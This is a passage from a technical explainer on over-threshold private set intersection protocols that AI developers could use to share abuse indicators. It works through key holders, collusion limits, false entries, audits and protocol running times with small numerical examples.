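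If the developers use a new random key for each run, a leaked key exposes only that run. One developer can create the key and send it to the others over encrypted connections that bypass the collector. Calculating each run's key from a permanent master key would be simpler, but anyone who stole the master key could calculate the key for every past and future run.

Developers can delete K as soon as they have built their tables, because after that each one only needs to remember which item it put in which bin. This precaution fails if even one developer keeps a copy, such as a forgotten backup.

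The collector should delete the tables too, though nobody else can check that it has. It won't need to delete them to save space. Six developers with up to 10,000 items each send about 29 megabytes in total per run, so a year of hourly runs takes up about 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The security proof doesn't depend on deletion, because it assumes that semi-honest parties keep every message.

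Old tables also lose their value at different speeds. An IP address may belong to someone else within weeks, while many people keep an email address for decades.

### How a key holder can process an item without seeing it

In the collusion-safe deployment, the developers no longer hold the key K. In the simplest form, a single key holder has K and applies it to each of a developer's items on request. An oblivious pseudo-random function (OPRF) is a protocol that lets them do this without the developer revealing the item or the key holder revealing K. Arpaci and colleagues use an OPRF by the cryptographer Stanislaw Jarecki and colleagues, which works with powers of numbers modulo a prime.

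This example uses the prime 23, though a real system needs a prime hundreds of digits long. Suppose a developer's item x hashes to H(x) = 4 and the key holder's key is 5. The developer wants to learn 4^5 mod 23 without showing anyone the 4.

1. The developer picks a random blinding exponent, here 3, and sends 4^3 = 64, which leaves 18 modulo 23.
2. The key holder raises 18 to the power 5 and returns the remainder, 3.
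3. The developer removes the blinding by raising 3 to the power 4. This gives 81, which leaves 12.

Calculating directly gives the same answer, since 4^5 = 1,024 also leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. The exponent 4 undoes the exponent 3 because the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. Raising one of these powers to the power 3 and then to the power 4 is the same as raising it to the power 12, which has the same effect as the power 1.

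The key holder saw only the 18, which could have come from 4 with the blinding exponent 3, 2 with exponent 6, or 3 with exponent 9. For each value the hash function can produce, exactly one exponent gives 18, and the developer chose its exponent at random. The key holder therefore can't narrow down the item, however fast its computers are, and the guessing attack fails here.

The developer knows that 4 raised to the power of the key leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. Finding the key from this is called the discrete logarithm problem. With a modulus as small as 23, the developer could try every exponent. For the primes of at least 2,048 bits that Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues used, no known method would find the key in a useful time on an ordinary computer.

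A second developer with the same item picks its own exponent, say 7. It sends 8, receives 16, and removes the blinding with the exponent 8 to get 12 as well. The key holder sees 18 from one developer and 8 from the other, and can't tell that they asked about the same item. Both developers hash the 12 together with the item to determine the item's bin and rank, so they place equal items the same way without sharing a key.

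### Dividing the key

A single key holder who colluded with the collector could make the guessing attack possible again, because together they would have the key and the tables. The protocol therefore allows several key holders, each with its own part of the key.

In the example, the key 5 could be split between two key holders, with one holding 2 and the other holding 3. The developer sends 18 to both. One returns 18^2, which leaves 2, and the other returns 18^3, which leaves 13. The developer multiplies the replies to get 26, which leaves 3, the same number that a single key holder with the key 5 returned. This works because exponents add when powers are multiplied.

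Someone who knows only that one part is 2 learns nothing about the sum, because the other part could be anything. Likewise, five of the six parts reveal nothing about the complete key. No key holder ever needs to see the complete key, and nobody has to assemble it during a run.

### Getting a share without learning the polynomial

The OPRF is enough for bins and ranks, but shares need more protection. If B used the OPRF to obtain an item's coefficients, it could calculate the share every other developer would send for that item. B and the collector could then check the other tables for any item on B's list, or any guess B submitted, whatever the threshold.

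To prevent this, Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues devised oblivious pseudo-random secret sharing, or oblivious secret sharing for short. A developer learns its own share of the item and nothing else about the polynomial. The key holders learn neither the item nor the share.

Their simpler version changes little in the example modulo 23. With a threshold of two, the key holder needs only one secret coefficient, which is 5 here. It raises participant 1's blinded item to the power 5 × 1 and participant 2's to the power 5 × 2. After unblinding, participant 1 has 4^5 = 12 and participant 2 has 4^10 = 6. The polynomial is now in the exponents, so the collector uses the interpolation weights, 2 and −1, as exponents too. It squares 12, which gives 6, and divides by 6 to get 1. A result of 1 means the exponent is 0, so the two items are the same.

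This version makes the collector compute powers for every test, which is slow. The version that Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues recommend, and that Arpaci and colleagues build on, produces shares that the collector can interpolate by ordinary multiplication and addition. The key holder has t − 1 secret exponents, and raising H(x) to each of them gives the coefficients of the item's polynomial. Participant i then gets its share in five steps:

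1. It sends the key holder the blinded hash of its item, along with a public number raised to the same blinding exponent.
2. The key holder calculates each coefficient in blinded form, multiplies it by a random mask, and sends back the results.
3. The participant removes the blinding, which leaves masked coefficients. It encrypts them with its own key and returns them.
4. Without decrypting anything, the key holder removes the masks, multiplies the first coefficient by i, the second by i² and so on, and adds them up. It sends the participant the encrypted total.
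5. The participant decrypts the total, which is its share P(i).

Step 3 uses the Paillier cryptosystem, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known numbers, without the decryption key. The masks hide the coefficients from the participant, and the encryption hides them from the key holder.

The key holder fills in the participant's number i itself, so B can't collect the shares of A, C and D by asking in their names, as long as the key holder checks who is asking.

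When there are several key holders, each holds a part of every secret exponent and every mask. One key holder combines the parts, which look like random numbers to it. The whole run then takes five rounds of communication. Developers can send all their requests in the same few batches, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with list length, but creating the shares takes longer than in the non-interactive deployment.

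### What one honest key holder guarantees

Arpaci and colleagues prove this deployment secure against semi-honest parties, provided at least one key holder does not collude with the collector. Their short proof relies on the earlier proofs for the OPRF and for oblivious secret sharing. If one part of the key stays secret, the complete key does too, and the collector's tables look random apart from the matches.

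If every key holder colludes with the collector, the condition fails and they can again test any guess. Each guess would take more computation, because they would have to compute powers of very large numbers instead of fast hashes. With three such powers per guess and an assumed 500 powers a second on each processor core, a thousand cores would need about seven hours to test all IPv4 addresses, which a company with a data centre could easily manage.

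As long as one key holder refuses to collude, the others can't test guesses on their own computers. They have to send each guess through the key holders as if it were an item on a developer's list, and the honest key holder has to answer. With t = 3, the collector and one developer gain little even if it answers. If A obtains its share for a guessed address, A and the collector still can't tell whether D holds that address too, because A's share and the number in D's table are only two points, and any two points fit.

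Two developers can get further. Suppose A and B both ask about the address from the example modulo 101 and receive the shares 22 and 54. They know that the polynomial has the form c₁x + c₂x², so they can solve

c₁ + c₂ = 22 and 2c₁ + 4c₂ = 54,

which gives 17 and 5. They calculate that D's share would be 47, and the collector looks for it in D's table. In general, the collector needs t − 1 developers for this test, one fewer than the threshold, because everyone knows that the polynomial's value at 0 is 0.

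Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues noticed this possibility and argued that it reveals nothing beyond the protocol's output, because if A and B had listed the address and D held it too, it would have reached the threshold and matched anyway. This argument holds only for addresses that A and B really hold. To list an address they had merely guessed, they would have to enter false data, which semi-honest parties don't do. For settings with several key holders and collectors, Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues also state a stricter condition, which requires at least one honest key holder and that no group of t − 1 colluding parties includes a collector.

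This explains why published accounts of the protocol's strength differ. Arpaci and colleagues list it as resisting "up to k collusions", where k is the number of key holders. That agrees with their theorem if the k colluders are the collector and all but one of the key holders. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* puts the limit at t − 2 participants, and only if certain special parties do not collude. The first limit, k, is the number of parties who can pool their keys before guessing becomes unlimited, while t − 2 is the number of developers who can work together without being able to test an item against someone else's list.

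*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* also offers two protocols without any special parties. The faster one still resists only t − 2 colluding participants, while the other resists collusion by all but one. In the second protocol, a participant gets the correct values for its shares only if it holds the same item as the designated participant that receives the results. A group of t − 1 colluders can therefore test an item only if all of them hold it, and then they would learn the answer from the output anyway. But in both protocols, one competitor still learns who holds its matched items.

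### Limiting the number of guesses

A key holder can't see what a developer is asking about, but it can count the requests. Arpaci and colleagues calculate that each participant makes 20 × 2 × M requests for shares in a run, where M is the size of the largest list, because there are 20 tables and each item gets two chances at a place in each. If the largest list has 10,000 items, each developer makes 400,000 requests. The protocol has no explicit limit, but a key holder could refuse to answer more than that.

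Under such a limit, A and B could test at most 400,000 guesses in a run, and only if they submitted guesses in place of their own lists and tried each guess in just one table. That covers about one in 10,700 IPv4 addresses, whereas a collector with K could test every address in seconds. The colluders could still do harm by choosing their guesses well, for example by testing 400,000 of their own customers or checking for one particular person. The limit would prevent an exhaustive search, but the developers would need another way to deal with dishonest entries in a shortlist of guesses.

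The key holders also need new keys for every run. They can't see the run number inside a blinded request, so if they reused keys, A and B could use next week's requests to test guesses against last week's tables. In the protocol by Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues, the key holder already draws new secret exponents for each run.

Deleting keys is more useful here than in the non-interactive deployment. If a single key holder destroys its part after a run, nobody can complete that run's key again, so the tables the collector kept stay unreadable even if hackers later break into every company involved. With a shared K, every developer would have to delete its copy for the same protection.

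Counting requests also lets the key holders learn when a developer's list is short, for example if it makes only 40,000 requests. The developer can avoid this by adding requests for random items until it reaches the limit.

### Who should hold the keys

Arpaci and colleagues allow participants to serve as key holders, so each of the six developers could hold part of the key and rely on itself. If A keeps its part secret, the theorem's condition holds even if the other five developers and the collector all collude. A doesn't have to judge whether an outside organisation is honest, or whether a court could order that organisation to hand over its part of the key.

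A would also control how many guesses the others can make about its list. No one can obtain a share for a guess without A's answer, and A can stop answering a developer that has reached its request limit. The limit therefore works even if the other key holders don't enforce it.

The same arrangement would allow a developer to act as collector, which is impossible when everyone shares K. Arpaci and colleagues recommend the collusion-safe deployment mainly for groups that have no neutral third party. But a developer acting as collector would see which of its rivals share abusers, and exactly who else holds its own matched items.

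The drawback is that every run needs an answer from every key holder. If A's server is down, the other five developers can't create their shares. If each key holder were available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be available for 94% of runs, so an hourly schedule would lose between one and two runs a day. With 33 key holders, only 72% of runs could go ahead. Any developer could also halt the matching for everyone by switching off its server, for example because it was in a dispute with the others or its lawyers had doubts.

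The work also grows with the number of key holders. With six developers making 400,000 requests each, every key holder processes 2.4 million requests for shares per run, including its own.

The run could continue with two key holders offline if the developers split the key with Shamir's secret sharing, so that any four of the six can answer a request. Vos and colleagues describe encryption schemes based on the same idea, in which any sufficiently large group of parties can decrypt a message together. With this split, however, four colluding key holders could answer requests without the other two, so A could no longer protect its list by itself. This change to the protocol of Arpaci and colleagues would need its own security proof.

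The developers could also use fewer key holders, such as two developers and an outside organisation. The other four developers would have to trust that at least one of these three won't collude with the collector, so it's important that the three don't share an owner, a computer system or a legal authority.

| Key holders | What keeps guessing in check | Absences a run can survive |
|---|---|---|
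| One outside organisation | It does not collude with the collector | None |
| Two developers and one outside organisation | At least one of the three does not collude | None |
| All six developers | At least one developer does not collude, so each can rely on itself | None |
| Any four of six developers | At least three developers do not collude | Two |

For a group of six large companies with engineers on call, having all six hold the key looks like the best starting point. A missed hourly run causes some delay, but they can repeat it. If the collector gets the complete key, the companies can't take back what the collector reads.

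All these arrangements assume that the key holders give correct answers. If one key holder used a different key for B than for everyone else, B's shares wouldn't fit with anyone else's, and B would get no matches. B couldn't distinguish this from a week in which nobody else had seen its suspects. The developers could check for it by all entering the same made-up item in every run. If it didn't match for B, they would know that something had gone wrong.

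## What colluding or dishonest developers can still learn or plant

Key holders can stop colluders from testing guesses on their own computers, but they can't stop anyone from learning from the protocol's normal output. Several developers who coordinate their inputs can use that output to test what rivals have flagged. They can also make an innocent customer look suspicious.

### How many colluders it takes to test a rival

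If c developers agree to enter the same guessed item, the protocol counts them as holders and reveals the item once t − c honest developers hold it too. If t − 1 developers collude, one honest holder is enough to reveal the item.

At t = 3, A and B could use this to find out whether anyone else has flagged a certain email address. They both enter the address, and it matches exactly when at least one of C, D, E and F also holds it.

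In the earlier example modulo 101, A and B could use their own shares, 22 and 54, and the known value 0 at x = 0 to work out that D's share would be 47. In an ordinary run the collector tests the group A, B and D anyway, and the result is 0 exactly when D's number in that bin is 47. A and B therefore get their answer from an honest collector without seeing D's table. They learn which developer holds the address only if the collector shows them its row of zeros and ones.

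This leak follows from the definition of over-threshold PSI, so better cryptography can't remove it. Even protocols described as resistant to collusion by all but one participant have it.

The developers could make such tests harder by raising t, but they would then miss more abusers. The table shows both effects for six developers. Its last two columns are based on an illustrative 50% chance that each developer an abuser uses will flag the abuser, independently of the others.

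| Threshold t | Honest holders needed with 1 colluder | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 | Missed abusers who use all six developers | Missed abusers who use four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 11% | 31% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 34% | 69% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 66% | 94% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 89% | 100% |

A dash means that the colluders would reach the threshold by themselves. Their item would match regardless of what the others held, so they would do better to have fewer members enter it.

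At t = 2, any developer can test the others without colluding. Raising the threshold from three to four forces colluders to recruit one more company, but it nearly doubles the share of abusers using all six services who are missed. Three therefore looks like the best starting point for a group of six. Developers with better detection could use a higher threshold. If each flagged 80% of abusers instead of 50%, a threshold of four would miss only 10% of those who use all six services.

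The number of colluders can exceed the number of companies that have decided to cheat. If two participants belong to the same corporate group, or pay the same contractor to compile their lists, one person could enter an item in both lists. The developers should treat such a pair as a single participant with one list.

### Why protection against cheats does not stop false entries

A and B may have flagged the address they test. If they haven't, they are using input substitution, which the semi-honest model assumes does not happen. A developer might do this to learn whether rivals suspect one of its large customers, or whether they have noticed accounts it uses to copy their models.

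A stricter standard, called malicious security, covers parties who may break the rules in any way. To prove that a protocol meets it, cryptographers compare the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that collects everyone's lists, computes the result and hands it out. The protocol meets the standard if a cheat can do no more with it than with the trusted party. But a cheat can give the trusted party a false list too, so malicious security does not prevent input substitution.

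Malicious security does have other benefits. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the trusted party rejects any list above a maximum size and fixes all lists before it releases results. A dishonest developer therefore can't enter unlimited guesses or change its list after seeing the outcome, but it can still abort the run before the honest parties get their results.

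Developers couldn't simply switch to this protocol, because it finds only items that every participant holds. Its "threshold" version depends on the size of the whole intersection. It also requires that the sender and the receiver do not collude. The protocol by Nevo and colleagues is secure even if all but one of the parties maliciously collude, but it also finds only items that everyone holds.

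The limit on list size is the most useful of these guarantees here. Nevo and colleagues describe an older design in which each party encodes its list as a long row of numbers. A dishonest party could set every number to zero, which would make every possible item appear to be on its list.

In the non-interactive deployment by Arpaci and colleagues, a dishonest developer can't go that far, but it can test more than M items. F has the key K, so with M = 10,000 and t = 3 it could put a share for a different guessed item into each of its 600,000 bins and test whether two other developers hold that item. With hourly runs, F could work through all IPv4 addresses in about ten months, and it would find at least 73% of those that two others held throughout that time.

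The collector could catch this crude version by counting the tables in which each match appears. A genuine match appears on average in at least 14 of the 20 tables, while each of F's matches would appear in only one. The published protocol doesn't include this check. If it did, F would have to repeat each guess in many tables, which would reduce its guesses to a few tens of thousands per run.

Making the whole protocol maliciously secure would be harder. A general method can convert any semi-honest protocol, but the result may be very inefficient, according to *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022). Security proofs can also be wrong. In *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI*, Han, Kim and colleagues found a flaw in an existing proof for a building block of modern PSI protocols and presented practical attacks in the malicious model.

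A dishonest developer would probably not rewrite the software, because it could run the standard program on a doctored list. Vos and colleagues describe a security model called augmented semi-honest, in which a party may change its input just before the run but then follows the protocol. No one could detect the cheating from the messages, because the messages would look exactly like those of an honest developer with the same list.

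### How false entries can incriminate someone

Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that false entries can mislead the other parties as well as expose their data. Suppose C and D have both flagged an innocent customer by mistake, and F enters the same customer for no reason. At t = 3, C and D see a match and may conclude that a third company has its own grounds for suspicion.

If a million innocent people have accounts with all six developers, and each developer independently flags one in 1,000 of them by mistake, the expected number who match at t = 3 is 0.02. If F enters all one million, a person matches whenever at least two of the other five developers wrongly flag them, and the expected number rises to about 10. Even if no developer cheats, the real number might be well above 0.02, because developers who look for the same warning signs will tend to make the same mistakes.

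Three colluders could create a match on a person whom no honest developer suspects. The honest developers would learn nothing about the match from the protocol, but the colluders could then announce it on the sharing platform. The collector would truthfully confirm that three participants had entered the item.

Outsiders may also be able to plant matches. Someone could sign up to several AI services with a stranger's email address and send prompts that are certain to raise alarms. This would work wherever a service lets people use an account before confirming the address.

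The best protection is to let nobody suspend an account until the holders have explained their suspicions to each other, which they have to do after a match anyway. The collector knows who the holders are, so F couldn't deny having entered the customer and would have to invent a case file. A developer that repeatedly had no evidence for its matched items would soon attract attention.

Under this rule, the holders must show competitors what a possibly innocent customer did, and the exchange takes time. The rule also does little against probing, because F gets its answer before anyone asks for evidence. If F's guess doesn't match, nobody else learns that F made it.

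The developers must also avoid counting a shared warning as independent evidence. If B, C and D warn F about a card and F adds it to its own list, the next run will show four holders, although nobody has found anything new. Each developer should therefore enter only items that it flagged on its own evidence.

### Limits, signatures and audits

A firm limit on list size makes bulk cheating much less productive. If F can enter only 10,000 of the million customers, it adds about 0.1 false matches on average instead of 10. But a limit doesn't protect a particular person whom F wants to test or incriminate, since that takes only one entry.

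To stop single false entries, someone has to check the developers' lists. In authorised PSI, a third party called a judge inspects and signs each item before the run, and items without a signature can't match. Bartusek, Garg and colleagues (2025) propose a related approach, PSI on authenticated inputs, for uses such as moderating content in encrypted messaging. The drawback for AI developers is that the judge sees every suspect on their lists.

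Falzon and Markatou's *Re-visiting Authorized Private Set Intersection* offers a compromise in which the judge sees only a sample of each participant's list. The participant first commits to the whole list by sending the judge a sealed version that it can't change later. The judge then picks items at random for the participant to open, and approves the whole list if those items are valid. Because the judge picks the items, the participant can't show only its genuine ones.

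Such audits catch bulk cheating far more reliably than single false entries. If the judge opens 100 items on a list of 10,000, the chance of catching the cheat depends on the number of false entries:

| False entries on the list | Chance that the judge finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 500 | More than 99% |

Penalties can make up for a low chance of discovery. Koster, Falzon and Markatou (2025), in *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI*, calculate how large the penalties for detected cheating must be to make honest input a rational party's best strategy. In the simplest version, a cheat who faces a 1% chance of discovery is deterred only if the penalty is more than 99 times the value of the false entry. The developers would struggle to agree on the value of knowing that a rival suspects a certain customer. The paper's protocol also makes audits more efficient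 because it sends about 21 times less data than Falzon and Markatou's protocol for lists of a million items.

Deciding what makes an entry valid is harder. An auditor can check a shop's list of buyers against its receipts, but there is no similar record for checking a suspicion. The judge could require that the account exists and that the developer recorded a reason for flagging it before the run. A determined developer could get round this by opening an account in the victim's name.

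Falzon and Markatou's protocols also compare only two lists, and they assume that the judge doesn't collude with the other party. In the collusion-safe deployment, a developer would have to prove to the key holders that each blinded request contained an approved item, without showing them the item. This would require a new protocol and a new proof. Until then, a judge could audit samples of the lists outside the protocol, but couldn't be sure that a developer had entered the list it had shown.

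### What repeated runs reveal

B learns from a single run that its payment fingerprint matched, and from a series of runs it also learns when the fingerprint reached the threshold. If the fingerprint doesn't match at ten o'clock but does at eleven, and B's list contained it both times, another developer must have added it in between. If the match later disappears, someone has removed the fingerprint, perhaps after clearing the customer.

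Colluders can use this to monitor an address. At t = 3, A and B could keep the address on their lists permanently and would learn within an hour when a rival first flagged it. An abuser with accomplices at both companies would then know when to abandon an account.

Absences can reveal who the holder is. In the Canadian tests, an institution took part only in hours when at least one outside address had connected to it. If AI developers also skipped runs when they had nothing to enter, A and B could identify D as the holder by noticing that their item stopped matching whenever D was absent. Developers can prevent this by taking part in every run and submitting tables of random numbers when they have nothing to enter. A server failure could still cause an absence, so the group might cancel any run in which someone is missing.

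Comparing only the changes since the last run would save work, but it can reveal more than comparing the full sets. Alborch, Chauvier and colleagues give a two-party example in *Updatable Private Set Intersection and Beyond*. The first party holds items 2, 6 and 8 and adds 1 and 5. The second holds 2, 5 and 6 and adds 1 and 8. Both now hold the same five items, and the result should show only that. But if the protocol compares the additions separately, the first party also learns that the second has just added item 1 and already had item 5.

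Even the number of changes can reveal information. If the first party deletes a shared item and sees that the other has deleted nothing, it knows the other still has the item. Alborch and colleagues solve these problems by padding every update to a fixed size, keeping the partial results secret and shuffling them before anyone sees the final list. Their solution is for two honest-but-curious parties. Arpaci and colleagues avoid partial results by comparing the full lists in every run, but the final results still change between runs.

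If the protocol ran weekly, A and B would learn only the week in which a rival flagged their address, and F's search through all IPv4 addresses would take 137 years instead of ten months. But weekly runs would be too slow to help against an attack that moves to its next target within hours. The developers could set a different schedule for each type of indicator, such as hourly for IP addresses, which soon go out of date, and weekly for email addresses.

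### What list sizes reveal

The list sizes that participants announce by default also become more revealing over time. If D's list grows from 2,000 items to 20,000 in a week, its competitors can tell that D has either suffered a large attack or installed a better detector.

Adding noise to M helps only if the developers also find a way to calculate M without announcing their individual list sizes. Even then, the protection weakens over many runs because the noise can only be positive. Suppose the largest list always has 9,400 items and the group adds a new random number between 0 and 2,000 each week. After a year, the smallest observed M will probably be within 100 of the true size. The developers could avoid this by keeping the same noise for months, but a sudden change in M would then show that the largest list had grown or shrunk.

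Agreeing on a fixed M and never announcing the real set sizes would be simpler. Vos and colleagues note that participants can usually hide their set sizes by adding dummy items up to a common limit, and the random numbers in the tables already serve as dummy items. With M = 50,000, six developers would need 60 million tests per run at t = 3, about a thousandth of the number in an average Canadian run. In the collusion-safe deployment, however, each developer would need to make two million requests for shares.

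A large M also lets a dishonest developer make more guesses. The developers should therefore set M only slightly above what they normally need. In an unusually busy week, a developer with more than M suspects would have to leave out the weakest ones.

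## Trust assumptions and running times of the available protocols

A larger M slows down every over-threshold protocol, some far more than others, and the protocols also differ in whom the participants have to trust. The collector design by Arpaci and colleagues is one of several. Lea Kissner and Dawn Song published the first in 2004. Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues followed in 2020, Chandran and colleagues in 2021 with Quorum PSI, and Ma and colleagues in 2024 with a two-server design. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* added two more in 2025, a fast one and a slower one that tolerates more collusion.

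*Privacy Preserving Collaborative Attack Campaign Detection*, a Delft master's thesis (Palanimurugan Vasanthakumari, 2026), compares these protocols by their trust assumptions and the work they require. The table adds running times at t = 3. All the trust conditions assume semi-honest parties, and the work column omits constant factors. A leader is a participant that starts a run and receives its result.

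| Protocol | Who must not collude | Who gets the output | Rounds | Work | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissner and Song | No restriction, up to N − 1 colluders | All participants | Grows with N | N³M³ | No implementation |
| Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues | The collector with every key holder, or in a group of t − 1 | Each participant, for its own items | 3 with one key holder | M(N log M / t)^(2t) | 26,800 s for 5 participants with 16,384 items |
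| Quorum PSI | Half the participants or more | The leader, for its own items | Grows slowly with N | About N × M | Public code broken in 2024 |
| Ma and colleagues | The two servers | The servers compute it for the participants | Constant | N × number of possible items | No public code |
| Arpaci and colleagues, non-interactive | The collector with any participant | Each participant, for its own items | 1 | t²M × C(N, t) | 170 s on average for 33 participants with about 144,000 items, collector's work only |
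| Arpaci and colleagues, collusion-safe | The collector with every key holder | Each participant, for its own items | 5 | t²M × C(N, t) | Creating shares takes about ten times longer than in the non-interactive version |
| Fast traceable protocol | Any t − 1 participants | The leader, with the holders' names | Several | t²M × C(N − 1, t − 1) | 30.43 s for 6 participants with 262,144 items |
| Slower traceable protocol | No restriction, up to N − 1 colluders | The leader, with the holders' names | Several | The same, plus about N²M extra steps | 298.64 s for 6 participants with 65,536 items |

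### Protocols with no collector, or with two servers

Kissner and Song turn each list into a polynomial whose roots are the items on it. If A holds the items 2 and 5, and B holds 2 and 7, the product of their polynomials is (x − 2)²(x − 5)(x − 7). The shared item, 2, is a double root. A polynomial's derivative is zero at a double root but not at a single one, and here it is 0 at 2, −18 at 5 and 50 at 7. For higher thresholds the participants take more derivatives. They do all of this on encrypted coefficients, so nobody sees the product.

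This design needs no collector, and even N − 1 colluders learn only what follows from the output. But the participants have to multiply their polynomials one after another, and every step uses slow encrypted arithmetic. For six developers with 10,000 items each, N³M³ is about 2 × 10^14 encrypted operations, which would take almost seven years at a million operations a second.

Ma and colleagues move the work to two servers. Each developer encodes its list, splits it into two shares and sends one to each server, so neither server can read the list alone. The servers can compute results for several thresholds without further input from the developers, so a group unsure whether to use a threshold of three or four could try both.

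However, the servers have to go through every possible item, including those that nobody has flagged. With six developers, checking IPv4 addresses takes about 26 billion evaluations, even if each developer has flagged only ten. IPv6 has far too many addresses for this, as Arpaci and colleagues point out, and nobody has a complete list of possible email addresses.

In Quorum PSI, the participants compare their lists with the leader's and then jointly count how many of them hold each of the leader's items. They never form groups of t participants, so the work grows roughly in proportion to N × M. This would be a great advantage for a group of 33 and a smaller one for a group of six.

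Quorum PSI's security guarantee requires an honest majority, so at most two of six developers may collude. Guan, van Assen and Erkin (2024) left it out of their analysis in *Collective Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection Protocols for Cyber Threat Intelligence* because its public code had unresolved problems with missing directories and libraries. Developers would probably have to repair or rewrite the code before using it.

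### Why papers rate the 2020 protocol differently

Sources disagree on the collusion limit for the protocol by Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues. Arpaci and colleagues put it at k, the number of key holders. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* puts it at t − 2 participants, where t is the threshold, provided that certain roles do not collude. Guan and colleagues put it at N − 1, where N is the number of participants. If six developers all served as key holders and used a threshold of three, these limits would be six, one and five.

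The rating of k comes from the 2020 paper, which describes k as both the number of key holders and the "collusion threshold". If the collector is not a key holder, no k colluding parties can test unlimited guesses.

The rating of t − 2 means that up to t − 2 developers can pool their shares without being able to predict anyone else's. Checking a prediction also requires the collector's tables, so the rating comes with a condition about roles.

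The rating of N − 1 applies to a group where every developer holds part of the key and enters a true list. One honest developer is then enough to keep the key secret. The rating doesn't apply to a group with one outside key holder, because that organisation and the collector could break the protocol without help from any developer.

The 2020 paper is also somewhat inconsistent. Its introduction assumes that the key holders do not collude with one another, but its protocol description requires only that one of them does not collude with any collector. A developer comparing protocols therefore has to check which roles a rating counts, because the number alone can be misleading.

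### How the fast traceable protocol finds a match

In the two protocols from 2025, the leader distributes shares of its items, the other participants change them, and the leader collects them again. Neither protocol has a collector or key holders.

Suppose B leads a run among the six developers with t = 3, and C and D also hold B's payment fingerprint. The computers store the fingerprint as the number 40 and calculate modulo 101. B, C and D use the points x = 1, 2 and 3.

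1. B hides the item in a random polynomial, 40 + 17x + 5x². The shares for B, C and D are 62, 94 and 35.
2. B sends the shares through an oblivious programmable pseudo-random function (OPPRF). In this two-party protocol, B attaches a number to each of its items, and the other party receives that number only for items it holds too. For any other item it receives a random number. C therefore gets 94 and D gets 35, while A, E and F get random numbers. None of them can tell whether their number is genuine, and B doesn't learn what they entered.
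3. The other five developers refresh the shares. Each picks a random polynomial that is 0 at x = 0 and sends every participant the value at that participant's point. Suppose the five polynomials add up to 4x + 2x². B, C and D then add 6, 16 and 30 to their shares, which become 68, 9 and 65.
4. The others attach their refreshed shares to their items and run the OPPRF in the opposite direction. B enters the payment fingerprint and receives 9 from C, 65 from D and random numbers from the rest.
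5. B combines its own share with every pair of the other five numbers. With C and D it gets 3 × 68 − 3 × 9 + 65 = 242, which leaves 40 modulo 101. This is the item B started with, so the item has reached the threshold.

B now knows the whole refreshed polynomial and can learn the names of all the holders by checking which of the remaining numbers lie on it.

The refresh in step 3 protects items below the threshold. Without it, C would return the same 94 that B had sent, and B would know that C held the item. B instead receives 9, which it can't recognise. The refresh doesn't change the result for a genuine match, because the added polynomials are all 0 at x = 0.

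### Why t − 1 colluders can undo the refresh

Suppose B and C pool what they know and want to find out whether D holds the item. They received the refresh values 6 and 16, and they know that the refresh polynomial has the form c₁x + c₂x². They can therefore solve

c₁ + c₂ = 6 and 2c₁ + 4c₂ = 16,

which gives 4 and 2. D's refresh value must be 30, and B remembers preparing the share 35 for D. If D returns 65, D holds the item. This works even if C has never flagged it, so B and C can test every item on B's list against D's list while following the protocol exactly.

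In general, t − 1 colluders can do this if the leader is one of them, and the protocol is secure against t − 2. At t = 3, it therefore protects the developers from a single curious company but not from the leader colluding with one other company. Quorum PSI requires an honest majority, so in a group of six it tolerates two colluders, one more than this protocol does at t = 3.

Colluders can also attack an honest leader. If t of them enter the same guessed item and the leader holds it, they receive shares that combine to give that item. They would then learn that the leader holds it, although only the leader is supposed to get a result.

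### What the slower version adds

The slower protocol prevents this attack on the leader by hiding a random number, instead of the item, in the polynomial. It also changes the refresh so that a participant gets the right value only for an item the leader also holds.

The new refresh uses oblivious linear evaluation. In this two-party protocol, a sender chooses the numbers a and b, and a receiver enters x and learns ax + b. The sender doesn't learn x, and the receiver doesn't learn a or b.

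Suppose E has to give D the refresh value 30, with all arithmetic done modulo 101. E splits 30 into 12 and 18 and picks a random number, 7. B enters its item, 40, and receives 7 × 40 + 12 = 90. D also enters 40 and receives −7 × 40 + 18 = 41. When B later adds the two results, it gets 30. If D's item had been 41, D would have received 34, and the sum would have been 23. The share would then be wrong, and B couldn't use it.

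C now gets a correct refresh value only if it holds B's item, so B and C can solve the equations only for items they both hold. If D also holds such an item, the item has three holders and B learns about D from the normal output. The protocol therefore remains secure against N − 1 semi-honest colluders.

The gain shrinks if colluders may choose their inputs. C can copy B's list before the run. Every item on the list then has two holders, so at t = 3 one honest holder is enough for a match, and B learns that holder's name. B and C therefore get the same information about B's list that they could get from the fast protocol.

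The slower, stronger protocol still makes cheating harder to hide. To cheat in the fast protocol, C only has to pass on the refresh values it received, and its own list can be genuine. In the slower one, C has to enter false items, which take up space on its list and which an auditor might find. A group that audits its members could consider this worth the extra computing time.

### Runs with a different leader each time

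In both traceable protocols, only the leader gets a result, and only for its own items, so each of the six developers would have to lead a run to learn which of its indicators matched. After six runs, each developer would know which competitors hold each of its matched items.

Guan and colleagues describe three types of protocol. In the first, only a leader learns its own matches, while in the second every party does. In the third, all parties learn every item that reached the threshold, including items they never held. To build this third type, they let each party lead a run, then merge the results with a private union protocol that hides who contributed which item. Developer F would then learn about the card that B, C and D had flagged without waiting for one of them to report it.

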